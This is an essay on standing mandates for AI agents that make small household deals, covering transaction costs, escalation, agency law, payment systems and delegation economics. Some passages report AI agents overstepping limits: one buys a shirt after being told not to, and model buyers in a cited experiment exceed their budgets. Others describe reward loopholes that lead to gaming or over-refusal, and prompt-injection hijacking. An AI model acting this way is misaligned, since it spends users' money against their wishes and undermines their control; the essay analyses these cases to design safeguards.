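# Standing authority and escalation rules for AI agents that make small recurring deals

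## Standing mandates and small recurring deals

A standing mandate is permission that someone gives once and that covers a series of future deals within stated limits. People have long given such permissions to each other: a landlord lets a property manager order any repair below a certain sum, for instance. They now also give them to AI agents, which are programs that can search, negotiate and pay for a person without supervision at each step. The person for whom an agent acts is its principal. Here the principal is an ordinary user with a household to run, and the deals are small and keep coming back, such as a payment for charging the car later at night or a cheaper brand of pasta in place of the usual one. (Banks use "mandate" more narrowly, for the record that authorises a charge.)

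Amazon already sells goods this way. According to its shopping guide, a customer can set a target price on an item and choose either a notification when the price drops or "auto-buy", where Amazon's assistant places the order. To consent, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, the customer types something like "buy these dumbbells for me when the price falls to $25", checks the details and ticks a box. The software then checks the price every 30 minutes and, when it reaches the target, charges the default payment method and notifies the customer that it has placed the order, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. The customer has 24 hours to cancel, and an unused request lapses after six months at most. A more cautious option, mentioned in Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), is a scheduled action that puts items in a cart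 for the customer to review before checkout.

This mandate covers one product at one price, so the software has almost nothing to judge. A thermostat can follow a more detailed one. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who did much of the early thinking about self-executing contracts, described the arrangement on his blog Unenumerated (2006). The owner of an air conditioner sets a temperature for each of three electricity prices: 72 degrees Fahrenheit at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, 74 at 22 cents, and 77 at 60 cents. The thermostat then uses these settings all summer to determine when to buy power. Szabo cited a California pricing scheme in which customers with such thermostats saved twice as much energy as customers without them. Three numbers are enough because the owner's wishes about cooling fit on one scale. An agent buying groceries or parking has to guess more, because wishes about those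 mostly don't fit on one scale.

### Why small deals fail without one

Worthwhile deals can fail to happen because people have to find out prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect what they get and settle disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, the economist Ronald Coase (1991) explained that an exchange does not take place if these costs are greater than the gain from it. Transaction costs are a modest share of the total in a house sale, but they can easily exceed the value of a 50-cent deal.

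Most of that cost is the buyer's mental effort. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, a paper he presented in 1999, Szabo assumed for the sake of argument that the payment technology cost nothing, and argued that the effort of deciding would still stop people from paying a few cents at a time for things online. Buyers are unsure what money they will have later, cannot easily observe what they are getting, and cannot weigh every alternative. The mental effort of comparing a large and varied set of cheap goods may outweigh their price. Szabo noted that most people could save a little on electricity by working out which appliances give them the least for the power they use, but they don't because the saving isn't worth the thought. The economist Arnold Kling, borrowing from the writer Clay Shirky, similarly argues in *Essay backup* that every payment, however small, forces someone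 to ask whether this much of one thing is worth that much of another.

The value of a person's time can be roughly estimated. *The Value of Time in the United States* uses random variation in prices and waiting times at the ride company Lyft, across more than 14 million observations, to estimate that riders would pay about 19 dollars an hour, or 32 cents a minute, to save time. Average pay gives a higher figure. Private-sector workers in the United States earned an average of 38.10 dollars an hour in November 2026, or about 64 cents a minute, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). These numbers suggest a range, though neither measures quite the right thing, since waiting for a car is not the same as answering a question and an evening at home is not paid work.

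Besides taking time to answer, an interruption disrupts concentration. In the *Attention hijacked* experiment, smartphone-style notifications appeared while participants did a Stroop task, a standard concentration test that usually involves naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Each notification slowed their thinking for about seven seconds, which is worth between four and seven cents at the rates above. This adds little to the cost of one question, but the study used social media notifications, and a question about money may well distract people for longer.

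A deal worth 30 cents is not worth a minute of the user's attention. A deal worth a dollar breaks even at about a minute and a half if the user's time is valued at average pay, and at a little over three minutes on the Lyft estimate. The user can spend that long opening a message, remembering what is in the fridge and deciding. Many small deals are therefore not worth making if the user has to approve each one, and a standing mandate lets the user decide once instead of every time.

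### The economists' case for agents

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and three fellow economists argue that AI agents could lower transaction costs enough to change which deals are possible. They argue that people want agents for the results, and will use them when an agent decides better than they would, or when it decides about as well, or even somewhat worse, for much less effort. The transaction costs Coase listed come from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance, all of which software can do at almost no cost per extra deal. The economists therefore expect agents to replace some human go-betweens and to take on tasks that nobody would have attempted before, because agents "reduce the threshold of 'worth doing'". These tasks include negotiating small purchases, once reliable digital identities and reputations let the two sides trust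 each other.

The second situation matters most for small deals. A user can sensibly hand groceries to an agent that chooses a little worse than the user would, if the errors matter less to the user than the attention saved. This fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, where Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in high-stakes markets, like housing and jobs, where people already work as agents. They also argue from economic theory, and treat the net effect on people's welfare as something researchers still have to measure.

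In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines a personal agent that has learned its user's tastes in detail. The user will put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip, and would pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity, but only off-peak. The agent shares these preferences with other people's agents and makes deals with them. In one example, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent posts a high price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery company's agent then works out whether to pay the fee or reroute the truck. Krier describes "a million micro-transactions in the background" and expects the practice to start with office thermostats and household chores.

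Krier concedes that agents do not eliminate transaction costs, and that some of these costs move into computing, privacy arrangements and setting up the agent. He argues that the remaining costs will be tiny, with pennies of computation replacing thousands of dollars in legal fees. That seems plausible for negotiation and paperwork, but less obviously true of getting a person's wishes into the software, which was Szabo's concern.

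Szabo raised two doubts about "intelligent agents" in 1999. He doubted that ordinary people had any simple way to express complicated preferences to a program, and that customers could easily tell whose interests a program served when someone else had written it. Language models have gone a long way towards answering the first doubt, since users can now just say what they want. But Shahidi and colleagues note that users cannot fully or consistently state their preferences, and that an agent can misread even what they do state. The second doubt remains largely unanswered. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends out, and warn that a platform's agent may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Amazon's auto-buy is an agent lent out by a platform.

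Both accounts also leave open when an agent should act alone and when it should defer to its principal. Shahidi and colleagues consider teaching the agent this distinction a central task in designing it. Krier lists the right level of deference among open technical questions, and trusts competition between providers to resolve much of the problem. But for a million background transactions to be both useful and safe, the agent must handle most of them without showing the user and still pick out the few that the user would want to see.

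### A household with a hundred offers a month

Suppose a user lives with a partner, owns an electric car and has given an AI agent a standing mandate for small household deals. The agent receives about 100 offers a month. Each offer the household wants would gain it between 20 cents and 10 dollars. The figures are invented and round, but offers like these already exist or need little new technology.

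| Offer | Gain to the household | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the car after 2 a.m. instead of in the evening | 40 cents to $2 | A full battery until the morning |
| Accept another brand of a grocery item | 20 cents to $3 | The usual taste or ingredients |
| Let a neighbour use the parking space for an afternoon | $2 to $8 | The space, for everyone in the household |
| Share data, such as a purchase history, for a discount | $1 to $10 | Information that it cannot take back |

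Each question to the user has an attention cost of 1 dollar, which is the value in money of the time and interruption involved. A dollar is somewhat high for a question the user answers by tapping "yes", and about right for one that requires checking a calendar. It corresponds to roughly a minute and a half of the user's time at average pay, or three minutes on the Lyft estimate. Asking about all 100 offers would use 100 dollars' worth of attention a month, or roughly two and a half to five hours.

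For each offer, the agent can close the deal without asking first (silent acceptance), turn it down without telling the user first (silent refusal), or refer the decision to the user (escalation). Suppose a power company offers 40 cents for a late charge. If the agent escalates and the user agrees, the household gains 40 cents but uses a dollar's worth of attention, so it would have been better off not hearing of the offer. A 6-dollar parking swap still leaves the household 5 dollars ahead after a question, but the question is wasted if the user has agreed to every such swap for a year.

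That waste is a needless escalation, a question whose answer the agent could have predicted, at stakes too small to justify asking. The opposite error is a missed escalation, in which the agent silently accepts a deal that the user would have refused. For example, it might accept a cheaper curry sauce that contains peanuts when the partner is allergic to them. An agent can avoid all missed escalations by asking about every deal, or all needless ones by never asking, but either policy maximizes the other error. A useful agent therefore needs an escalation threshold between these extremes, meaning a level of confidence below which, at given stakes, it asks instead of acting.

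An agent can also make a mistake by silently refusing a deal the user would have liked. The loss is usually limited to the gain the household missed, a few dollars at most. But the user gets no receipt for a refused offer, so an agent that is too cautious can keep refusing good deals for a long time before anyone notices.

### Small does not mean harmless

The price of an offer shows what the other side will pay, but the user may lose much more by accepting it. Taking 80 cents to delay charging can leave the car half empty on the morning of a long drive. Small losses also add up. If the agent closes five unwanted deals a month at 2 dollars each, the household loses 120 dollars a year, though no single entry looks worth a complaint. Szabo worried about "salami frauds," in which a seller deliberately spreads tiny false or inflated charges so widely that customers who read only a summary never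 catch them.

Deals that are not about data also give away information. Shahidi and colleagues mention vitamin purchases, from which a company might infer a pregnancy, and an employer who believed the inference might offer a lower salary. A grocery agent that accepts a discount on prenatal vitamins saves its user a dollar or two but may reveal a pregnancy to strangers before the user has told their family.

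Some deals also affect people who never agreed to them. The user's partner, for example, may come home to find a neighbour's car in the parking space. In Krier's example, a truck that avoids the fee on one street may carry its fumes down another, where the residents need their own agents to object. Krier also accepts that someone must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because that determines who pays whom. Volume can also do harm, even when each person has a good reason to act. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where AI has made tailored cover letters so easy to write that employers may receive far more of them and find it harder to pick the right candidate.

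## What a standing mandate authorises in law and in payment systems

A user might tell an agent to handle small household deals, "nothing over $10". A payment system can enforce that limit but not the user's unstated wishes, for instance that peanuts must stay out of the house or that the parking space has to be free when their partner's parents visit. The law on human agents does take account of such wishes, because an agent's authority depends on what the agent had reason to think its principal wanted.

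### Actual, implied and apparent authority

In the United States, the standard guide to agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises court-made law. It does not bind the courts, but they often follow it. Under section 2.01, which appears in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way.

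Section 2.02, printed in full in Open Casebook's *Agency*, a chapter of a free law textbook, sets the scope of this authority. An agent may do what the principal "designated or implied" and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction, given the context and the facts the agent has notice of. A human assistant who knows about the partner's allergy therefore has no authority to buy the peanut sauce, however cheap it is.

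In law, express authority covers the acts a principal states, and implied authority covers the acts that go with them. Someone asked to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. Standing mandates rely heavily on implied authority. *The Next AI Frontier*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example "order my regular grocery order every Sunday", an instruction nobody can carry out for long without some discretion.

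Apparent authority protects the other side of the deal. It depends on what the third party reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, and that belief must trace back to something the principal said or did. A shop can therefore hold a principal to a purchase that the principal had privately forbidden. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority: it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it. If the same rule covers software, a user who cancels a mandate in a chat with the agent, but leaves the agent logged in at the supermarket, may still have to pay for what it orders. (Actual authority can also lapse without any cancellation, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree.)

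Cheap deals often come with small print, which an agent may accept along with the deal. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and she understands that she may do nothing more. A magazine sends a cheque with a term on the back under which endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. The manager has no actual authority to release those claims, because she does not believe that the photographer wants her to. However, in a case described in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the court held homeowners to a manufacturer's terms printed on the wrapping of shingles that their roofers had opened, though the homeowners never saw those terms.

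The two cases are easy to reconcile because people who hire a roofer expect him to buy and open shingles, while nobody expects depositing a cheque to settle a legal dispute. Accepting a grocery discount whose terms require sharing a year of purchase history seems to me more like depositing the cheque than buying the shingles.

### Whether these doctrines fit software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, each of whom agrees to it. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the user is acting through a tool and is as bound by a bad purchase as if they had made it themselves.

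Contract law poses less of a problem. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed it. It is still unsettled whether the user can escape a contract that the software had no permission to make. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

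Section 2.02 would adapt to software fairly easily, because a court can ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood, without deciding whether a program believes anything. An agent's duties are harder to transfer. Under the American Law Institute's text, a human agent must stay within its actual authority, follow lawful instructions and take no benefit from third parties in deals for the principal. Somebody has to owe these duties, and the obvious candidate is the company that provides the software agent.

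A principal can waive that last protection in advance for a whole type of transaction, which is useful for standing mandates. The agent must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and the transactions must be of a kind that both could expect in the ordinary course. A user could, for example, let a grocery agent earn commission from a pasta brand, but a vague line in the terms of service would probably not be sufficient disclosure.

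### Older rules for payments nobody checks

Banks and regulators dealt with recurring small payments long before AI agents existed. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under section 1005.10, in the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, if a bill varies from month to month, the company or the bank must normally send the customer written notice of the amount and date at least 10 days before each transfer. But it may let the customer choose to receive notice only when the amount falls outside an agreed range or differs from the last payment by more than an agreed sum.

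Suppose a household chooses a range of $80 to $140 for its electricity bill. It then gets advance notice of a $162 payment but not of a $131 one. After the notice, the household can stop the payment by telling the bank at least three business days ahead, which leaves roughly a week to object. If it does nothing, the payment goes through. The rule therefore lets the household override a payment, whereas an agent that escalates waits for an answer.

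If a household asks for notice only when a bill differs from the last one by more than $25, a bill that grows by $20 a month can rise from $80 to $320 in a year without triggering a notice. A limit set as a fixed range would trigger one in the fourth month. An agent that compares each deal only with the one before has the same weakness. Regulation E will not cover most of an agent's purchases, because it defines preauthorised transfers as ones that recur at substantially regular intervals.

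The European Union's rules on strong customer authentication address a different problem, theft. They normally require two independent proofs of identity for an online payment, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, as published in 2018, lets a bank skip this check for an online payment of up to €30. The bank must check the customer again once the unchecked payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or, if it chooses to count payments instead, once there have been more than five. For a series of equal payments to the same payee, the bank can check the customer only when the series is set up.

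A small limit on each payment and a cap on the running total restrict how much a thief can spend with a stolen card before the bank asks for proof of identity. That proof establishes who is paying, but not whether the customer wants the goods. An agent could work under similar limits, with the total resetting each time the user reviews its deals, but at each reset it would have to ask whether the user wants what it is buying.

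In the United Kingdom, customers can authorise variable recurring payments straight from a bank account. The user approves a mandate once, with maximum limits and a frequency, according to the *VRP integration checklist* from the payments firm TrueLayer. The merchant can then collect further payments without new authorisation if each fits those limits. A payment that does not fit cannot go ahead under the mandate. This is stricter than the American notice, and safer for the customer if the limits are right, but if a household sets its limit slightly too low, a payment it wanted may fail.

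### A purchase under Google's payment protocol

All these rules were written for payments that a company collects from a customer. When an agent does the buying, the shop and the bank also need proof that the user gave it permission. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that proof, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, is now developing the protocol further. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, replaced the "intent" and "cart" mandates of early descriptions with a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers what it may pay.

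The documentation uses the example of a pair of gold sneakers that cost $199. The user sets a limit of $200 at one named shop, and the permission lasts an hour. AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps of a purchase in the user's absence:

1. The agent turns the user's request into drafts of the two mandates, listing the acceptable items, shops and amounts. The drafts are "open", meaning that they do not yet refer to a particular purchase.
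2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows the drafts to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software adds a cryptographic signature. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The user then leaves.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout with the items and the price.
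4. The agent "closes" both mandates by filling in the details of this purchase and signing them with its own key. A hash, a short code computed from the checkout, ties them to it, so that any later change to the cart would show.
5. The credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the user's limits. If everything fits, it issues a payment token.
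6. The shop compares the cart with the limits in the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. Both send signed receipts.

These checks have to run in ordinary code as well. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent's instructions. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, but the signed limits cap its spending.

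The protocol also lets the shop or the wallet escalate a purchase to the user. If either cannot tell whether the purchase meets one of the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the actual cart. A shop can do the same when the request does not name a specific product. An agent that suspects the user would dislike a purchase, however, has to decide for itself whether to ask.

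Standing mandates are more developed for payments than for items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page lists a range for each payment, a set of allowed payees, a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. One example permits a monthly payment up to 12 times. Together with an expiry date, the budget works as a cumulative cap, which limits the total value of deals the agent can make over a period without asking the user. A seller therefore gains less by splitting a large charge into small ones. The wallet must track earlier payments to enforce the cap.

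The item list is more rigid because it consists of exact product codes, and the specification does not yet allow an agent to spread one list over several checkouts. An agent could substitute a cheaper pasta only if the user had already approved that exact product. Without a list, the agent could presumably buy anything the shop sells. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as "no peanuts", but a shop that does not recognise a limit has to treat it as failed. Half of the household's offers, such as charging a car after 2 a.m. or lending out a parking space, are not purchases and do not involve a cart.

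If a dispute follows, an investigator can recompute the hashes and match the mandates to the receipts. A match is strong evidence that the user approved certain limits and that the purchase met them. It is much weaker evidence that the limits reflected what the user had asked for, because the agent drafted them. A user who asked for peanut-free sauces and then confirmed a list of 30 products on a phone has signed for all 30, including any that the agent got wrong. The specification leaves others to decide how long companies keep these records and how anyone retrieves them.

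### Approving each purchase or approving a budget

When the payments company Stripe launched a wallet for agents in its Link service, users had to review every request, product manager Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The agent sends a request with the amount and some context, the user gets a notification and approves it, and Link gives the agent a single-use card number. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let users set spending limits and choose when agents could act alone.

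By late November 2026, Link had added a choice between confirming every purchase and setting a budget within which the agent buys on its own, according to Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control*. Some agents that use Link still ask every time. Meta's personal agent Muse, for example, has the user approve the total of every purchase, according to Stripe.

It makes sense for an agent to ask before buying a $60 coat, but not before making a grocery swap that saves 80 cents. If the user approves a budget once, the agent can make dozens of purchases without asking again. But a budget limits only the amount spent. Link can also tie a card number to a particular merchant, which restricts what the agent can buy a little further, though a supermarket sells both the sauce the partner can eat and the one the partner can't.

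In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. The figures are for payments in general, so they may understate how many people would let an agent decide on a 50-cent payment.

### The shirt that the agent should not have bought

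A purchase can be within the spending limit and still be unauthorised. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the agent's provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

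This can happen because the user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the agent still holds a valid access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's system, so the shop sees only the token and fills the order.

Under section 2.02, a human assistant would clearly have had no actual authority, because the user said not to buy, and the low price would make no difference. But the retailer has a decent argument that the agent had apparent authority, because the user had connected it to the account and the retailer had no way to know about the instruction. If that argument succeeded, the user might owe the retailer for the shirt and have a claim against whoever is responsible for the agent.

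AP2 would stop the purchase in some shops. UCP, a protocol that shops and agents use to handle orders, requires a shop that has agreed to use AP2 mandates to refuse any checkout without one, so the order fails if the user signed nothing that allowed a purchase. But if the user had signed a mandate in March for clothes under $30 at this shop, valid for a year, the agent could use it to buy the shirt in June, and every check would pass. A standing mandate makes this kind of error more likely because an old, broad permission stays valid after the user gives newer, narrower instructions. The agent's provider would have to narrow or suspend the mandate whenever the user says something that conflicts with it.

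Luitel proposes that each task carry its own reference number and signed limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the retailer check those limits before taking the order. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has proposed a similar system called "Intent Services", according to PYMNTS. It would let companies register and look up, before, during and after a transaction, what a consumer authorised. For an 80-cent deal, the extra record would have to cost almost nothing, and users would need some protection against a permanent list of every small thing they wanted.

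Agents also sometimes ignore price limits that exist only in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer products, and some buyers agreed to pay more than their budget. Today's models are considerably more capable and may do this less often, and the experiment did not involve household deals of a few dollars. Still, a wallet that blocks payments above the limit is a better safeguard than an instruction, because it works however the agent behaves.

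### Who bears the loss

US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, as Davis Wright Tremaine explain. These limits do little for small deals, because if an agent wastes $6, the law allows the bank to leave the customer with the whole loss. The card networks' "zero liability" policies are more useful, since they can cover losses from the first dollar. The card issuer usually refunds the customer and can then pass the loss back to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the payment.

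But a purchase by the user's own agent may not count as unauthorised. For credit cards, the federal definition of unauthorised use requires that the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so the retailer's argument about the shirt could defeat the claim. For debit cards, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Both definitions also require that the customer received no benefit, and the user received a shirt. Both refer to a "person", so it is unclear how they apply to software.

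PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reported in November that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, which would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the error. Users probably now bear most losses of a dollar or two themselves, because a dispute takes more time than the money is worth.

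### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It is mainly a competition bill, and its official title begins with promoting competition and reducing the cost of switching between online services (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to let users appoint outside agents and give those agents access "on the same terms as a user". Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules.

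The bill would also partly settle who owes the duties, by placing them on agents and, in effect, on their providers. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Because expectations go well beyond a signed spending limit, an agent that knew of the allergy and bought the peanut sauce would probably breach this duty even if the price, shop and product code all matched the mandate. Users could not waive these protections, so the commission from the pasta brand, which the common law would allow with proper disclosure, might become illegal.

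Under the bill, agents would have to record their actions in real time, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. But Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and the payment service's records, which the shirt dispute lacks. The bill also does not establish when an agent's purchase binds the user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

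## How much discretion to give a delegate

A wallet can block every purchase over $10, but somebody has to decide whether $10 is the right limit. The agent will miss deals the user would have liked if the limit is too low, and can spend money the user would rather have kept if it is too high. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with managers and regulators in mind.

*On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), by the economist Bengt Holmström, gives the standard model. A principal relies on a delegate who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot reward good choices or fine bad ones, and can only set which actions the delegate may choose from. A standing mandate for small deals works in much the same way, since a grocery agent, for example, gets no bonus for choosing the right pasta.

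### Deriving the cap

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates Holmström's main example, which can be adapted to grocery shopping. Suppose the agent does a small top-up shop every week. The right amount to spend depends on what the household has run out of, and lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10. The agent knows the right amount each week, while the user knows only that every amount in the range is equally likely. The user's loss is the square of the gap between what the agent spends and the right amount, so a gap twice as large is four times as bad. The agent has a bias, b, which means that it prefers to spend b more than the right amount. Here b is 0.3, or $3.

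With free choice, the agent overspends by 0.3 every week, for a loss of 0.3², or 0.09. If the household instead fixed a single amount, the best one would be the midpoint, 0.5 ($5). The average squared gap between 0.5 and a random point in the range is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the household would do slightly better by spending $5 every week, whatever it needs, than by giving this agent free choice.

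A cap, c, does better than either. If the right amount is below c − b, the agent spends b too much. If the right amount is higher, the cap binds and the agent spends exactly c. The agent therefore spends c whenever the right amount is between c − b and 1, and the best single amount for those weeks is the midpoint of that range, (c − b + 1)/2. Setting c equal to that midpoint gives c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3, the cap is 0.7, or $7. It binds when the right amount is above 0.4, and 0.7 is halfway between 0.4 and 1.

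Calculus gives the same answer. The expected loss is (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3, and its slope, b² − (1 − c)², is zero at c = 1 − b.

In 40% of weeks the agent still overspends by 0.3, which contributes 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.036, to the loss. In the other 60% it spends 0.7 when the right amount could be anything from 0.4 to 1. The average squared gap in those weeks is 0.03, which contributes 0.018. The total loss is 0.054, 40% less than under free choice. For any bias b up to one half, the loss under the best cap is b² − 4b³/3.

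| Bias | Best cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with one fixed amount | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A cap barely matters for an agent with a small bias. At a bias of one half, the cap binds every week, leaving the agent no discretion, and with a larger bias the user should fix the amount. If the user cannot use payments, no other arrangement does better, according to a 1991 proof by Melumad and Shibano that Anesi and Seidmann cite.

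Squaring the loss is a mathematical convenience, and a household may well count a dollar overspent as just a dollar lost. The best cap would still be 0.7, because the midpoint of an evenly spread range is also its median. How widely the right amount varies matters more. If it could be anything from $0 to $20 and the bias stayed at $3, a capped agent's advantage over a fixed amount would be about nine times as large, by Anesi and Seidmann's formula. A household that needs much the same things every week gains little from an agent with discretion and could use a repeat order.

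### When a range is the wrong shape

The cap leaves the agent an unbroken range of choices. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that such a range, or interval, is the best set to offer if the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Otherwise, the principal may do better by removing options from the middle.

Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that is reluctant to end without a verdict. If the evidence for murder is unclear, the jurors may compromise and convict on a lesser charge, even when they are sure the defendant is innocent of it. A judge can prevent this by restricting the verdicts they may reach.

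The same thing can happen with groceries. Suppose the household needs $10 of extra food when guests are coming and nothing extra otherwise. An agent with a $3 bias and a $10 cap will spend $3 in the weeks without guests. But if it may spend only $0 or $10, it will spend nothing in those weeks, because the $3 it would like to spend is closer to $0 than to $10. It will still spend the right $10 when guests come, so the bias does no harm. A short list of approved purchases can therefore control a biased agent better than a price limit, provided the list matches what the household needs.

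### Formal and real authority

A user who dislikes caps and lists could keep the final say on every deal. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this may achieve little. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal and a delegate each investigate a set of possible projects. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If only the delegate learns this, the principal approves his proposal, because his favourite is usually acceptable to her and picking blindly could be worse. The delegate then has real authority, although the principal keeps formal authority.

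*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if people keep the formal sign-off. A household agent that shows the user three of the forty sauces in a shop has already made most of the decision. If it instead asks "switch to another curry sauce and save 80 cents?", it has chosen the alternative itself, and the user can't judge the swap without looking up the ingredients.

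Checking a human delegate more often can make the delegate investigate less, because the effort is wasted if the principal overrules the result. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a simple model in which an AI investigates for the principal and the delegate is a human employee. In one example, the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the principal as her own favourite. Without the AI, the employee always investigates, and the principal gets 80% of the best possible result. With an AI that finds the answer half the time, the employee's effort also falls by half, and the principal gets only 70%. By the paper's formula, the AI has to find the answer more than 75% of the time for the principal to benefit.

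This argument for leaving the delegate alone mostly fails for software. Athey and colleagues note that effort is no significant burden to an AI once it is built, so a user can overrule a grocery agent every day without reducing its effort. (Its provider pays for computation and might limit its searches to save money, but not because the user overruled it.) The person's effort becomes the problem instead. Athey and colleagues warn that people who work with a good AI may "fall asleep at the wheel", and a user whose agent is nearly always right has the same reason to stop reading its questions.

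Two of Aghion and Tirole's other points apply better here. They note that a project's rate of return leaves out the attention it takes from headquarters, so projects that need this attention should have to earn a higher return. If answering a question takes $1 worth of attention, a deal the agent has to ask about should bring in at least $1 more than one it can close alone.

They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the delegate acts without approval and the principal can later reverse the decision at a cost. She will do so only when the loss exceeds that cost. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation window works this way. If cancelling takes a dollar's worth of attention, a sensible user lets a 60-cent mistake stand, so the right to cancel protects the household from a bad $9 order but not from a long run of bad 60-cent ones.

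### Where an AI agent's bias could come from

An AI agent can act as if it had a bias, and an obvious source is its provider's financial interest. A provider that takes a 5% commission from sellers earns more from every extra dollar the user spends, so it may build or tune its agent to encourage spending. People already accept something similar from human advisers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of financial advisers, whom clients use despite disliking the fees because the advice is worth more to them.

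Training can also produce a bias that nobody intended. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, doubt that most current agents have hidden goals of their own, but warn that developers may give a system an incomplete objective, or that the system may find loopholes that earn a high score without doing what the developers wanted. If a developer scores a shopping agent by the number of deals it closes, for example, the agent will probably learn to close some that the user would have refused. If the developer penalises it for every complaint instead, it may learn to refuse too much, since users rarely complain about offers they never saw. By the same calculation as before, the remedy for that bias is a minimum rather than a cap.

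A spending cap does not prevent bias in what the agent buys. An agent can stay under the cap every week while favouring a pasta brand that pays its provider. To prevent this, the user would have to restrict the choice of brands or find an agent whose provider does not take such payments.

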